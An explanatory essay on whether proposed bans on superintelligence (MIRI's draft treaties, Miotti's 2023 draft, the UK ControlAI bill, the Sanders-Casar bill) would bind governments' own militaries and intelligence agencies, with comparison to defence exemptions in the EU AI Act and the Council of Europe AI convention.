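# Can a Ban on Superintelligence Bind Governments' Own Militaries and Intelligence Agencies?

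## What it means for a ban to bind a state's own agencies

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Many leading AI companies aim to build it, and since 2023 scientists, politicians and campaign groups have proposed laws and treaties to forbid it, at least for a time. Most proposers have had companies in mind. Governments also develop AI through their armed forces and intelligence services, and much of that work is secret. A ban that stopped only companies could move the work into government laboratories.

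The definition of superintelligence differs between proposals. The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a public appeal from October 2025, concerns systems that would outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". The press release for the same appeal, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), uses "most cognitive tasks". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refers to AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". The difference between "most" and "all" would matter to a defence ministry. If an agency owned a system that beat every human at breaking codes, planning operations and writing malicious software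 but still negotiated badly, the system would be lawful under a ban that used "all", while under one that used "most" its legality would depend on how many cognitive tasks it did better than humans.

A ban is a legal prohibition on developing or deploying superintelligence, whether by treaty or national law. A state exemption excludes military, intelligence or national-security activity from a rule that binds everyone else. For instance, a legislature might forbid anyone to train a superintelligent system except for national defence.

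A classified programme is work that a government keeps secret from the public and, often, from most of its own officials. Secrecy alone does not violate a treaty; an air force can spend ten years designing an aircraft in secret. A covert programme is a classified programme that breaks a commitment the state has made. From outside, the two look much the same (a guarded site, a vague line in the budget, staff who cannot discuss their jobs). A ban could also turn a classified programme into a covert one without anybody deciding to cheat. This would happen if a laboratory continued work that had been lawful because nobody told it that the treaty had taken effect.

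### The October 2025 statement

The best-known call for a ban is a statement by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The Institute launched it on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The signatories want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" to last until most scientists agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public firmly supports building it. The Institute has since counted more than 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

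It is unclear from the sentence who should enact the prohibition or who would have to obey it. Companies appear only in the paragraph of context above the demand, and that paragraph does not mention governments. The appeal had to suit thousands of people, so the omission is understandable and probably does not reflect a wish to exempt the armed forces. The signatories whom Hardin lists include Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff under two presidents. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, describes the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban "in the usual sense". On his reading, somebody would still have to decide whether a military laboratory must meet the requirement.

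A classified programme could hardly meet the two conditions for lifting the prohibition on its own, because outside scientists cannot vouch for a system whose design they are not allowed to examine, and the public cannot consent to a programme it has never heard of. The programme might still benefit if open research elsewhere satisfied both conditions.

Des Browne, a signatory and former UK Defence Secretary, set out his reasons for supporting a ban in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a 2026 commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank. He wants the United Kingdom to prohibit the development of superintelligence "on British soil" and then build a coalition of states to prohibit it globally. Read plainly, a rule about British soil would apply to a Ministry of Defence laboratory as much as to a company, but not to a British project on an ally's territory.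 Browne does not discuss either case, and his targets throughout are the AI companies.

### How a treaty binds the whole state

Treaty law is less vague than these appeals. Its basic rules are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since January 1980. Under Article 26, a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. The parties describe this rule, known as *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept"), as universally recognised in the convention's preamble. Under Article 27, a party may not use its internal law to justify a failure to perform. Article 46 preserves a narrow exception for cases where a state's consent to a treaty manifestly violated its fundamental rules about who may conclude treaties. A government that had joined a ban could not justify a breach by arguing that its official-secrets law kept inspectors out, or that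 the statute founding its intelligence service permitted all kinds of research.

The party to a treaty is the state, which can act only through people and institutions, so the law needs a rule about whose conduct counts as the state's. That rule is in the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists that codifies international law. The articles are not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly only took note of them, in Resolution 56/83 of December 2001. But the International Court of Justice has described the central rule as customary law, which binds states without any signature.

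Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is an act of the state, whatever the organ's functions or place in the hierarchy. The article does not name armies or spy agencies, but the Commission's commentary extends the rule to organs "of whatever kind or classification". An agency's acts remain the state's even if the government gives it separate legal personality, accounts and liabilities. The same holds if national law denies that the agency is an organ, provided that it in fact acts as one.

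Under Article 7, a state is also responsible for organs that exceed their authority or disobey instructions, as long as they act in an official capacity. The International Law Commission illustrates this with the Caire case, in which two Mexican army officers tried and failed to extort money from a French national, then took him to the local barracks and shot him. The claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had used their status and the means that came with it. It held that this was so even if they had acted outside their competence and their superiors had countermanded an order. An intelligence chief who kept a forbidden AI project running against the president's orders would put the state in breach in the same way.

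A government's lack of power to compel compliance does not excuse it either. In the Pellat case of 1929, the French-Mexican Claims Commission held a federal state responsible for its provinces even where the constitution gave the central government no control over them. Although intelligence services differ from provinces, the same reasoning seems to apply to a service that its ministers no longer control.

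A state is less readily responsible for its contractors than for its own agencies. Under Article 8, a private group's conduct becomes the state's when the group acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, and funding alone does not establish control. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras, the Nicaraguan rebels whom it funded and equipped. The court declined to treat everything the contras did as American conduct, since that would have required proof of effective control over the operations in question. An international criminal tribunal later preferred a less demanding test, "overall control", for a different legal purpose. By analogy, if an agency funded a private laboratory generously but did not direct or control its research, that research might not be an act of the state. A treaty can close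 this gap by requiring each party to prevent anyone on its territory from building the forbidden system. A state that failed to do so would then itself be in breach, since states are responsible for omissions as well as acts.

### From the treaty to the laboratory

All these rules determine who is responsible after a breach. The International Law Commission said explicitly that its articles leave each treaty to define what states must and must not do. If the parties to a ban exempt their militaries, a military project does not breach the ban, so there is no wrongful act to attribute to anyone.

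The remedies also come late. Under the United Nations' text of *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, a state in breach must stop, offer assurances against repetition where circumstances require them, and make full reparation. An injured state may respond with countermeasures, suspending some of its own obligations toward the offender until the offender complies. All these remedies depend on another government finding out about the breach, and on the damage being something that can be repaired or paid for. Mexico's liability, for example, did nothing for Caire himself. Scher and colleagues regard the threat from a misaligned superintelligence, one whose aims conflict with human interests, as irreversible. If they are right, reparation is nearly meaningless.

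A ban has to work inside the government before any breach occurs, and signing a treaty does not accomplish that. In many countries, a treaty gives officials no enforceable instructions until the legislature turns it into a statute. Even then, the staff of a signals-intelligence agency work from directives, many of them classified, so someone with authority over the agency has to withdraw the old directives and issue new ones. This may be difficult if the agency has a large data centre that the legislature has never debated. The official who drafts the order may not know that the project exists, in which case the order will not mention it, and the project's managers can tell themselves that the order applies to someone else.

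If the data centre keeps its funding, chips and engineers, the agency keeps the capacity to resume work, whatever the order requires, and a later director may find a use for it. The ban also needs inspectors with security clearance, a right of entry, somewhere to report, and enough knowledge of AI training to recognise what is on the machines. A parliamentary committee without clearance cannot do this. Domestic oversight may satisfy a country's own legislators, but foreign governments will want more than another state's word. Scher and colleagues expect every party to want assurance that the others have no secret AI projects, and they make verification a central part of their draft agreement. They also concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

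### Four questions

The difficulty of binding a state's own agencies is really four difficulties, and a proposal can succeed on some of them and still fail.

1. Coverage: do the words of the ban apply to state agencies? They fail to when the drafters write in an exemption, or address the rule only to companies.
2. Acceptance: would governments agree to such a ban and mean it? Some may refuse to sign, and others may sign and order their agencies to cheat.
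3. Obedience: would the agencies do as their governments told them? An agency may hide a project from its own leaders, or keep what they have ordered it to destroy.
4. Staying in: would the state remain a party? It may withdraw, lawfully and in the open, once it decides that the ban no longer suits it.

Success on one question can make another harder. Broader coverage means a government has to give up more by signing. An agency's obedience does not prevent cheating when its leaders order it, and a more disciplined service will carry out a covert programme better. Withdrawal differs from the other failures because it need not involve any breach. Under Article 13 of the United Nations text, a state cannot violate an obligation that does not bind it at the time of the act, so a party that has properly left may immediately do what the ban had prohibited.

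### The security dilemma

Much of the doubt about whether states would accept a ban and stay in it comes from an old idea in international relations, the security dilemma: steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. If two neighbours both want peace but one is worried about its border, it might buy two hundred tanks. The other sees tanks that could cross the border as easily as guard it, and buys three hundred. The first then orders more. Both have now spent a great deal and are in more danger than when they started. The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, traces the problem to the lack of any authority above states that could enforce their agreements. Even a government that is sure of its neighbour's good intentions today cannot be sure of them in ten years, and it cannot guarantee its own. In *Cooperation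 under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Jervis argued that states cooperate more readily when being cheated would do them little harm, when both gain a lot from restraint, and when each expects the other to keep its side. It also helps if defensive measures look defensive. If the first country had built concrete bunkers along the border instead, its neighbour would have had less reason to buy tanks, because bunkers cannot be used to invade.

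## Whom the draft bans of 2023 to 2026 bind

Several groups have drafted legal text for a ban. Two draft treaties, from 2023 and 2025, address states directly and would apply to their armed forces. Only some parts of a British bill from September 2026 expressly bind the government. An American bill from the same month forbids any "person or entity" to build superintelligence, but US courts normally presume that the word "person" excludes the federal government. The drafts are much clearer about what a military may not do than about who could verify its compliance.

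### The 2025 draft agreement

Under Article I of the agreement by Scher and colleagues, each party "does not develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" superintelligence by any means. Each party must also prohibit and prevent such development within its borders and jurisdiction. The duty not to develop binds the government's own bodies, and the duty to prevent extends the ban to contractors. No article makes an exception for defence or intelligence.

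An agency would also find it hard to argue that its project was not superintelligence. Article II's working definition is an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could apply that test to a half-trained system, so the article presumes that any unauthorised AI development that breaks the agreement's limits is an attempt at superintelligence. A navy could not excuse an oversized project by saying that its purpose was to improve sonar.

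The main limit is on training, in which computers adjust a model's internal numbers until it performs well. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations it takes. Under Article IV, a party may not conduct a run above 10^24 FLOP or let anyone in its jurisdiction do so. For further training of models that existed before the agreement, the ceiling is 10^23 FLOP. Both ceilings are below the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025.

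Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need permission, whoever conducts them. The party must first report all the training code and data to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's technical staff. Inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing, on site, and either may refuse. Suppose the US Air Force wanted to train a model on classified radar recordings, using 5 × 10^22 FLOP. A Chinese official would have to come to the building and sign, and the technical staff could examine the recordings under supervision. Scher and colleagues foresee classified training data and propose access logs and a ban on carrying storage devices out. Even so, an air force would probably not accept this. It would more likely keep its runs below 10^22 FLOP, where no permission is needed, or ask for one of the exceptions that the technical body can grant to activities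 it considers safe. The examples in the text are safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A defence project could formally qualify, but Washington or Beijing could veto it.

Article V requires each party to keep every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents at a declared site. The H100 is a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The 16-chip threshold follows from the training limits. At half their peak speed, in a low-precision number format, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a hidden cluster of that size would be of little use for a forbidden run. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, governments must hand over a register of all larger clusters, with locations, quantities and serial numbers where these exist, and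 they must update it at least every 90 days.

The register also includes military clusters. Under Article X, the technical body passes everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China, so each would get an inventory of the other's military AI hardware. Article V applies to clusters within a party's jurisdiction, so parties could dispute whether it covers a data centre on a foreign base or aboard a ship.

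### Military data centres and secret sites

The draft makes one concession to the security services. Under Article VII, inspectors continuously verify how the chips at declared sites are used, but their methods may vary with how sensitive a site is for national security. A sensitive site might have more automated monitoring and fewer rooms open to foreign inspectors. In their notes, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres, some of which exceed the chip limit but do no AI-related work. They still think someone must verify that these sites do no dangerous work. They also worry that different rules for different sites could look unfair and weaken the agreement.

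The draft has a safeguard to keep this concession from becoming an exemption in practice. If the technical body decides that it cannot get enough assurance about some hardware, the owner must switch the hardware off, and inspectors must confirm that it stays off. An agency that refuses monitoring therefore loses the use of its machines. The safeguard is weaker against the United States and China, because they are initially the only members of the Executive Council created by Article III, and each member may veto the technical body's decisions. As written, the US could veto an order to switch off a data centre belonging to its own National Security Agency, and China could do the same for the People's Liberation Army. Britain and France could not block such orders unless they obtained seats on the council.

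The draft relies on espionage and informants to find undeclared sites. Parties promise not to use deliberate concealment to defeat each other's satellites and other remote monitoring. Article X protects whistleblowers, expressly including public officials and contractors. Parties may not dismiss, prosecute or imprison whistleblowers, and must offer them and their families asylum.

The whistleblower protection applies to anyone who gives credible information in good faith to the coalition "or a Party". It would therefore cover an American officer who told the Chinese government about a hidden cluster in Nevada, or a Chinese officer who told the CIA about one. Most countries treat such conduct as espionage or treason, so the parties would have to rewrite their secrecy laws. The provision may still be necessary because, as Scher and colleagues admit, states may be unable to gather intelligence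 on work inside a rival's military facilities.

### Who can refuse an inspection

A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of a site that one party suspects, declared or not. It is the most direct way to find out what is happening in a closed military building. Under Article X, any party may request one, and the host must grant access within 24 hours of the council calling for it. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. A country need not accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

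The council must approve each inspection by consensus, and Article III requires consensus for all the council's "proactive" decisions. Neither article requires a member to recuse itself when the site is its own. The United States could therefore block an inspection of an American base, and China one of a Chinese base. Scher and colleagues consider these two countries the most able to build superintelligence. Any state that later joined the council would gain the same power.

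States outside the council cannot block an inspection, but they have some control over who carries it out, because the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection must both approve the team. The technical body is supposed to keep lists of acceptable inspectors for this purpose, which would help if the parties filled them in before any dispute arose. A government with something to hide could still argue over names while the 24 hours ran out, and Article X has no provision for a deadlock.

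A veto would not end the matter, because each of the two powers runs its own verification effort and its analysts would surely treat a refusal as evidence. The accused member could apparently also block a formal finding of violation, since that too looks like a proactive decision. But Article XII lets a party with credible evidence take "Protective Actions" on its own authority, including cyber-sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. The council reviews an action only afterwards, and the parties agree not to treat measured actions as provocative. If Washington refused to open a laboratory in New Mexico, Beijing could therefore move from sanctions to sabotage before anyone had settled the facts. The US is very unlikely to regard an attack on one of its bases as unprovocative because it had signed Article XII.

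The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposal has another version without this veto. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It imposes the same core duties but has a new international agency monitor the chips. The agency's council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. A majority of the council can order a challenge inspection, so no government can stop one alone. The agency also keeps information about declared training runs confidential unless it finds a violation, and this confidentiality would make it easier for a defence ministry to hand over its code.

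The inspected state still has a say over who inspects it. But this version would bind American and Chinese agencies more tightly than the November 2025 agreement, so the two governments would find it harder to sign. Scher and colleagues chose a small council because they think powerful states will join only if the agreement serves their security and economic interests.

### "Civilian or military": the 2023 draft

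An earlier treaty draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023), covers militaries more explicitly than either of these. It proposes that each state prohibit the "civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP. A separate paragraph prohibits superintelligence, and even human-level AI, "for civilian or military purposes". The draft defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance in "most or all domains", which avoids the loophole in definitions that require "all".

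Miotti's draft is stricter than its successor, the 2025 agreement, in one respect, because it covers "possession". The 2025 agreement would let a military keep running a large model it had trained before the ban, subject to the monitoring rules, while Miotti's text would require it to give up any model above the threshold. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed that threshold by mid-2025.

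The verb is weaker, though, because each party "undertakes to prohibit" these activities but does not also promise to refrain from them. A government lawyer might argue that a state had met this duty once it passed a law against military AI projects, even if its own laboratories then pursued them. This reading is strained, because a prohibition on "military development" that left out the state's own forces would cover almost nothing. Still, the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests ruled out such a reading by having each party undertake "to prohibit, to prevent, and not to carry out" the tests, and similar wording would settle the point here.

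Inspection is the larger weakness. States must report the amount and location of large concentrations of advanced hardware, and Miotti wants the procedure to allow the detection of "undeclared or secret facilities". But the draft only commits the parties to negotiate a protocol for independent evaluators and an international agency to verify compliance. Until those negotiations finished, nobody would have a right to enter a military site. The draft also requires civilian AI developers, but not military ones, to share evidence of dangerous development through a special channel. Suspected projects go to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a response. The treaty would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification, so its prohibition on military development could bind two states well before any inspection body existed.

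### The British bill and the Crown

When a government makes national law, it must decide whether the law applies to itself. The Labour MP Alex Sobel made the first attempt at a ban in the British Parliament when he introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. It is a private member's bill, one brought by an individual member rather than the government. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers would not support the bill but were exploring narrower measures on national-security risks.

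ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on the extinction risk from superintelligence, wrote the bill and published a draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The wording of the version Parliament prints may differ in places. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg supported the drafting.

Under a long-standing rule of UK law, a statute binds the Crown only by express words or necessary implication. The Crown here means the executive: ministers, their departments, the armed forces and the intelligence services. Courts find a necessary implication only when they are satisfied that Parliament must have meant to bind the Crown, not merely because the law would work better if it bound the Crown.

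In *Lord Advocate v Dumbarton District Council* (1989), the House of Lords held that road and planning laws did not bind the Ministry of Defence, which had taken over part of a public road without the local authorities' permission while building a security fence at the Faslane submarine base. In *Black* (2017), the Supreme Court held that the ban on smoking in enclosed public places did not bind state prisons. A ban on superintelligence that did not mention the Crown would probably not bind a ministry either.

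Parts 2 and 3 of the ControlAI draft expressly bind the Crown, using the same sentence in sections 11 and 16, "This Part binds the Crown." Part 2 makes it an offence to develop superintelligence, intentionally or recklessly, and to deploy or operate it. Part 3 regulates "precursors", such as computing power and certain dangerous skills, and forbids automated AI research.

This would affect work that British agencies might well want to do. Under section 3, superintelligence is an AI that can cause serious damage to UK security because of its ability to neutralise or circumvent the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. An AI with that ability would qualify even if an agency fully controlled it. Section 5 lists precursor skills, among them breaking into computer networks and designing weapons without meaningful human direction. Work designed to materially improve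 such a skill counts as helping to develop superintelligence, which is an offence. GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency, therefore could not lawfully train an AI to become much better at hacking on its own. Under section 7, it is no defence to intentional development that the work was meant "to produce benefits of any kind", which presumably includes benefits to national security.

### Penalties for a ministry

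Part 4, on enforcement, covers challenge inspections, suspension notices, emergency directions and penalties, but has no clause binding the Crown. The two Parts before it do have one, so the omission appears deliberate and would probably favour a ministry in court. A court might still infer that Part 4 binds the Crown, on the argument that Parliament would hardly forbid a ministry to build superintelligence and then let it turn inspectors away.

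There may be a good reason for leaving out the penalties, since British law does not usually allow the Crown to be prosecuted, even when a statute binds it. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, for example, imposes its duties on government departments but exempts them from its enforcement notices and criminal penalties. The safety regulator can instead issue a formal reprimand called a Crown censure, as it did to the Ministry of Defence after three army reservists died on a selection march in the Brecon Beacons in 2013. However, the Act does apply its inspectors' powers of entry to the Crown. ControlAI leaves the Crown out of the part containing both the inspections and the penalties, so a ministry could have a legal duty while no inspector had a clear right to check whether it complied.

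The fines would achieve little even if they applied. Under section 17, an organisation convicted of an offence under Part 2 can be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A ministry has no turnover, so its maximum would be £18 million, a very small sum beside a defence budget of tens of billions. The money would come from the Treasury and go back to it. The court may add a daily fine of up to 5% of average daily turnover for a continuing offence, but for a ministry this would be zero.

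The threat to individuals is more serious. Section 17 sets a maximum of life imprisonment for a person convicted under Part 2, and section 22 extends liability to anyone partly responsible for another's offence. Following orders is not among the defences. If these sections applied to public servants, a GCHQ director would have a strong personal reason to refuse an unlawful instruction. The draft should say plainly that they do. The 1974 Act has such a provision, which makes individual Crown servants liable to prosecution although their department is not.

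Even if Part 4 did bind the Crown, the inspectors would answer to a colleague of the ministers they were inspecting. The draft gives the power to authorise inspections to the Home Secretary, who is also responsible for MI5, the domestic security service. Inspectors must have regard to the need to protect national-security information. The Home Secretary may, but need not, pass enforcement functions to another public authority, which could in principle be a more independent body with security clearance.

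Staff would have trouble reporting a project. The draft calls for anonymous reporting and all the protections of the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, but that Act does not cover employees of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. If someone did reveal a project, the courts could declare it unlawful, since Part 2 binds the Crown whatever happens to Part 4.

Section 38 confines the bill's offences to activities carried out in the United Kingdom, so the bill, like Browne's rule about British soil, would not reach a team working entirely at an ally's laboratory. A data centre at a British base in Cyprus would be a harder case, because activities count as carried out in the UK if a substantial part of the technical or organisational steps takes place there. A project run from Whitehall would probably meet that condition even if its chips were abroad.

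### "No person or entity" in the American bill

On 3 September 2026, five days before Sobel introduced his bill, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced one for the United States. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their short summary of the bill, proposes that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence. It sets a low bar for superintelligence, since a system qualifies if it matches human performance across a broad range of tasks or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A system also qualifies if it could plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had set rules for it. The agency would also enforce the ban and supervise the destruction of any existing superintelligence.

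The phrase "no person or entity" may not cover the federal government, because US courts have long presumed that "person" in a federal statute excludes it. The leading recent case is *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019). A company owned a patent on a method of handling undeliverable mail, and the US Postal Service asked the Patent Office to review it under a law that allowed "a person" to request a review. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that the Postal Service was not a "person" under that law. Congress's general definition of "person" for federal statutes lists individuals, companies and associations, but not the government. Courts depart from the presumption only if the text or context gives some sign that Congress meant otherwise.

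An older case, *Nardone v. United States* (1937), is more helpful to Sanders and Casar. The Supreme Court decided that a wiretapping ban addressed to "no person" covered federal agents. It said the presumption that such wording excludes the government exists to protect the government's established prerogatives and to avoid absurd results, such as forbidding a police driver to speed after a criminal. The Court found that neither concern entitled agents to tap telephones. A lawyer could argue similarly that a law against a danger to all humanity makes no sense if the Pentagon may create that danger. The government would reply that national defence is as well established a prerogative as any. President Franklin Roosevelt took roughly this position in 1940, when he authorised wiretaps on suspected spies and wrote that the Court could not have meant its ruling to cover grave matters of national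 defence.

"Entity" might cover government agencies, though "person" does not. The Air Force is an entity in ordinary English, and the presumption concerns the word "person". But the penalties suggest a narrower meaning. Sanders and Casar's bill would punish persons with up to 20 years in prison and entities with the "corporate death penalty", which normally means the forced dissolution of a company, and a court could not dissolve the Air Force. Much therefore depends on the bill's definitions, and the summary does not mention the armed forces or the intelligence agencies.

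Congress could easily remove the doubt by defining "person" to include government agencies, as the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 does for agencies other than the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the nuclear programme. But this might achieve little, because the same Act also allows the President to authorise the Defense Department to make atomic weapons. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms they propose with existing penalties for "unlawfully developing nuclear weapons", but the federal government develops such weapons lawfully. A ban modelled closely on nuclear law would therefore let national laboratories do work that it forbids private ones to do.

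Enforcement inside the federal government would be awkward even with perfect definitions. The President can dismiss both the head of a cabinet-level agency and the Secretary of Defense at will. If he wanted a secret project to continue, he could tell the regulator not to interfere and dismiss a regulator who refused. Congress could make this harder by giving the agency independent inspectors, an express right to enter classified sites, and a duty to report to the intelligence committees.

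The table sets out how each text treats the state that adopts it.

| Text | Addressee | State exemption | Who inspects the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | States, which must also restrain everyone in their jurisdiction | None, but lighter monitoring at sensitive sites | US and Chinese inspectors and the technical body; challenge inspections need the consent of both powers |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | States, as above | None, but monitoring varies with sensitivity | A new international agency; a council majority approves challenge inspections |
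| Miotti | States, for "civilian or military" AI | None | Nobody until the parties negotiate an agency and a protocol |
| ControlAI (UK draft) | Persons, and the Crown in Parts 2 and 3 | None in the prohibitions; Part 4 is silent on the Crown | The Home Secretary's inspectors, if Part 4 binds the Crown |
| Sanders and Casar (summary) | Any "person or entity" | None stated, but the presumption about "person" may create one | A new federal agency, if its powers extend to other departments |

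## AI laws that exempt defence, and the case against exempting states from a ban

Campaigners and individual legislators wrote the draft bans, and no government has adopted one. The AI rules that governments negotiated themselves are a better guide to what they will accept. Two binding texts cover many states: the European Union's AI Act, and a human-rights treaty on AI from the Council of Europe, a separate organisation with 46 member states. Both leave out defence and national security.

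### The exemption in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, forbids some uses of AI, such as emotion recognition in workplaces, and imposes duties on the makers and users of systems it classes as high-risk. The security exemption is in Article 2(3), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 2*. The Act does not affect member states' powers over national security, whatever kind of body they entrust with the work. It also does not apply to AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". According to an EU document on EU Monitor, the exclusion extends to the output of AI systems when it is used in the Union only for such purposes.

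The exemption depends on a system's purpose, regardless of who owns it. The Act doesn't cover a private company that runs an AI system for an intelligence service, but it would arguably cover a defence ministry that used AI to screen applicants for clerical jobs.

Recital 24 in the Act's preamble covers systems whose purpose changes. If an army buys software that recognises faces in drone footage and later lends it to the police for use at football matches, the software comes under the Act and the police must ensure it complies. If the developer sells it for both uses from the start, the developer must ensure compliance, though the army's own use stays exempt. If an army adopts a civilian system, the military use falls outside the Act. The legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), expects suppliers to both markets to make at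 least two versions, only one of which complies.

This arrangement makes some sense for face recognition, which does harm when somebody uses it, but it would do little about a system that was dangerous before anyone used it. The Act mostly doesn't cover research and development done before a system reaches the market or enters service, and its duties for the most powerful general-purpose models apply to providers that put them on the EU market. If a ministry trained a superintelligence and lost control of it during testing, there would have been no civilian use to bring it under the Act.

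### How the exemption grew

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed in April 2021 to exempt only AI for "military purposes" from the AI Act. Member states objected that security and intelligence work had to be exempt too, according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a think-tank study that draws on interviews about the negotiations. In November 2021, after eighteen governments had sent written comments, Slovenia, which then chaired the governments' talks in the Council of the EU, added an explicit exclusion for national security. In its report to the Council, Slovenia called this the main change to the Act's scope.

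France appears to have pressed hardest for the defence exemption. Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025), in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, analysed more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors. On 18 November 2022, the French representative said that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported France at a later meeting. The governments' negotiating position that month exempted military, defence and national-security uses, in line with the wishes of "a number of Member States" (Agence Europe, *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*). The European Parliament eventually gave way on the exemption.

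In the documents Maggiore and colleagues describe, the governments were arguing about cameras, border controls and police databases, which their agencies already used or wanted to buy. A ban on superintelligence would prohibit something no agency yet has. The French position therefore shows how strongly governments resist EU supervision of their security services, but it is weaker evidence that they would refuse one narrow prohibition.

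### The Council of Europe's convention

Article 3(1) of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI (2024) requires each party to apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. But two later paragraphs exempt most of the agencies that matter for a ban.

Under Article 3(2), a party "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities related to protecting its national security interests. A party may still choose to apply it, and either way the activities must respect international law, including human rights law, and the party's democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes defence without these conditions: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." Article 3(3) also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights,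 democracy or the rule of law.

According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the national-security exemption applies regardless of who carries out the activity. If a system has both security and civilian uses, the convention still covers the civilian ones. The report also explains that the drafters took the defence wording from the organisation's founding statute, which excludes national defence from its work. The defence exemption is therefore poor evidence of what governments would accept in a body where they could negotiate about armies.

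Governments disagreed about whether the treaty should exempt national security. EU governments did not give the Commission a mandate to negotiate on the subject. According to GPPi's interviewees, US officials wanted the treaty to cover national-security uses. They argued that states such as China would then have to accept limits on their security services in order to join, and that democracies should not excuse themselves on security grounds. The US officials gave in when the EU and other states refused to change their position.

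So a government with very large intelligence agencies does not always ask for an exemption. But these officials served in the Biden administration, and the convention consists of general principles. A government gives up much less by promising that its spies will respect human rights when they use AI than by promising never to build the most powerful AI.

### The objections, and national competence

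Campaign groups objected to both texts. ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs* reproduces an open letter in which a coalition asked negotiators to reject blanket exemptions for national security. *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023), by CINGO, which represents non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, starts from the European Convention on Human Rights. This was a strong position because that convention does not exclude national security from its scope. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) wanted to let states restrict the AI treaty on security or defence grounds only where the activity complied with human rights law. The condition in Article 3(2) partly meets this demand, and GPPi credits civil society with winning it. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe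 Framework Convention on AI* (2024) still calls the result a "blanket exemption".

Other critics questioned where the exemptions end. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, or ECNL (2022), asked whether "military purposes" in the AI Act would include peacekeeping and conflict prevention. A government might exploit this uncertainty. Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* reports that three groups want the European Commission to act against Hungary's use of facial recognition. Hungary has not invoked the exemption, but the article argues that it easily could.

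Vogiatzoglou objects that the AI Act's exemption arguably conflicts with EU Court of Justice case law, which would prevail over the Act. In 2020 the court ruled that the national-security exception in EU law protects only purely governmental activity. EU law still applies, for example, when a state obliges telephone companies to store customers' data for its intelligence agencies. The AI Act's exemption, however, also covers private companies.

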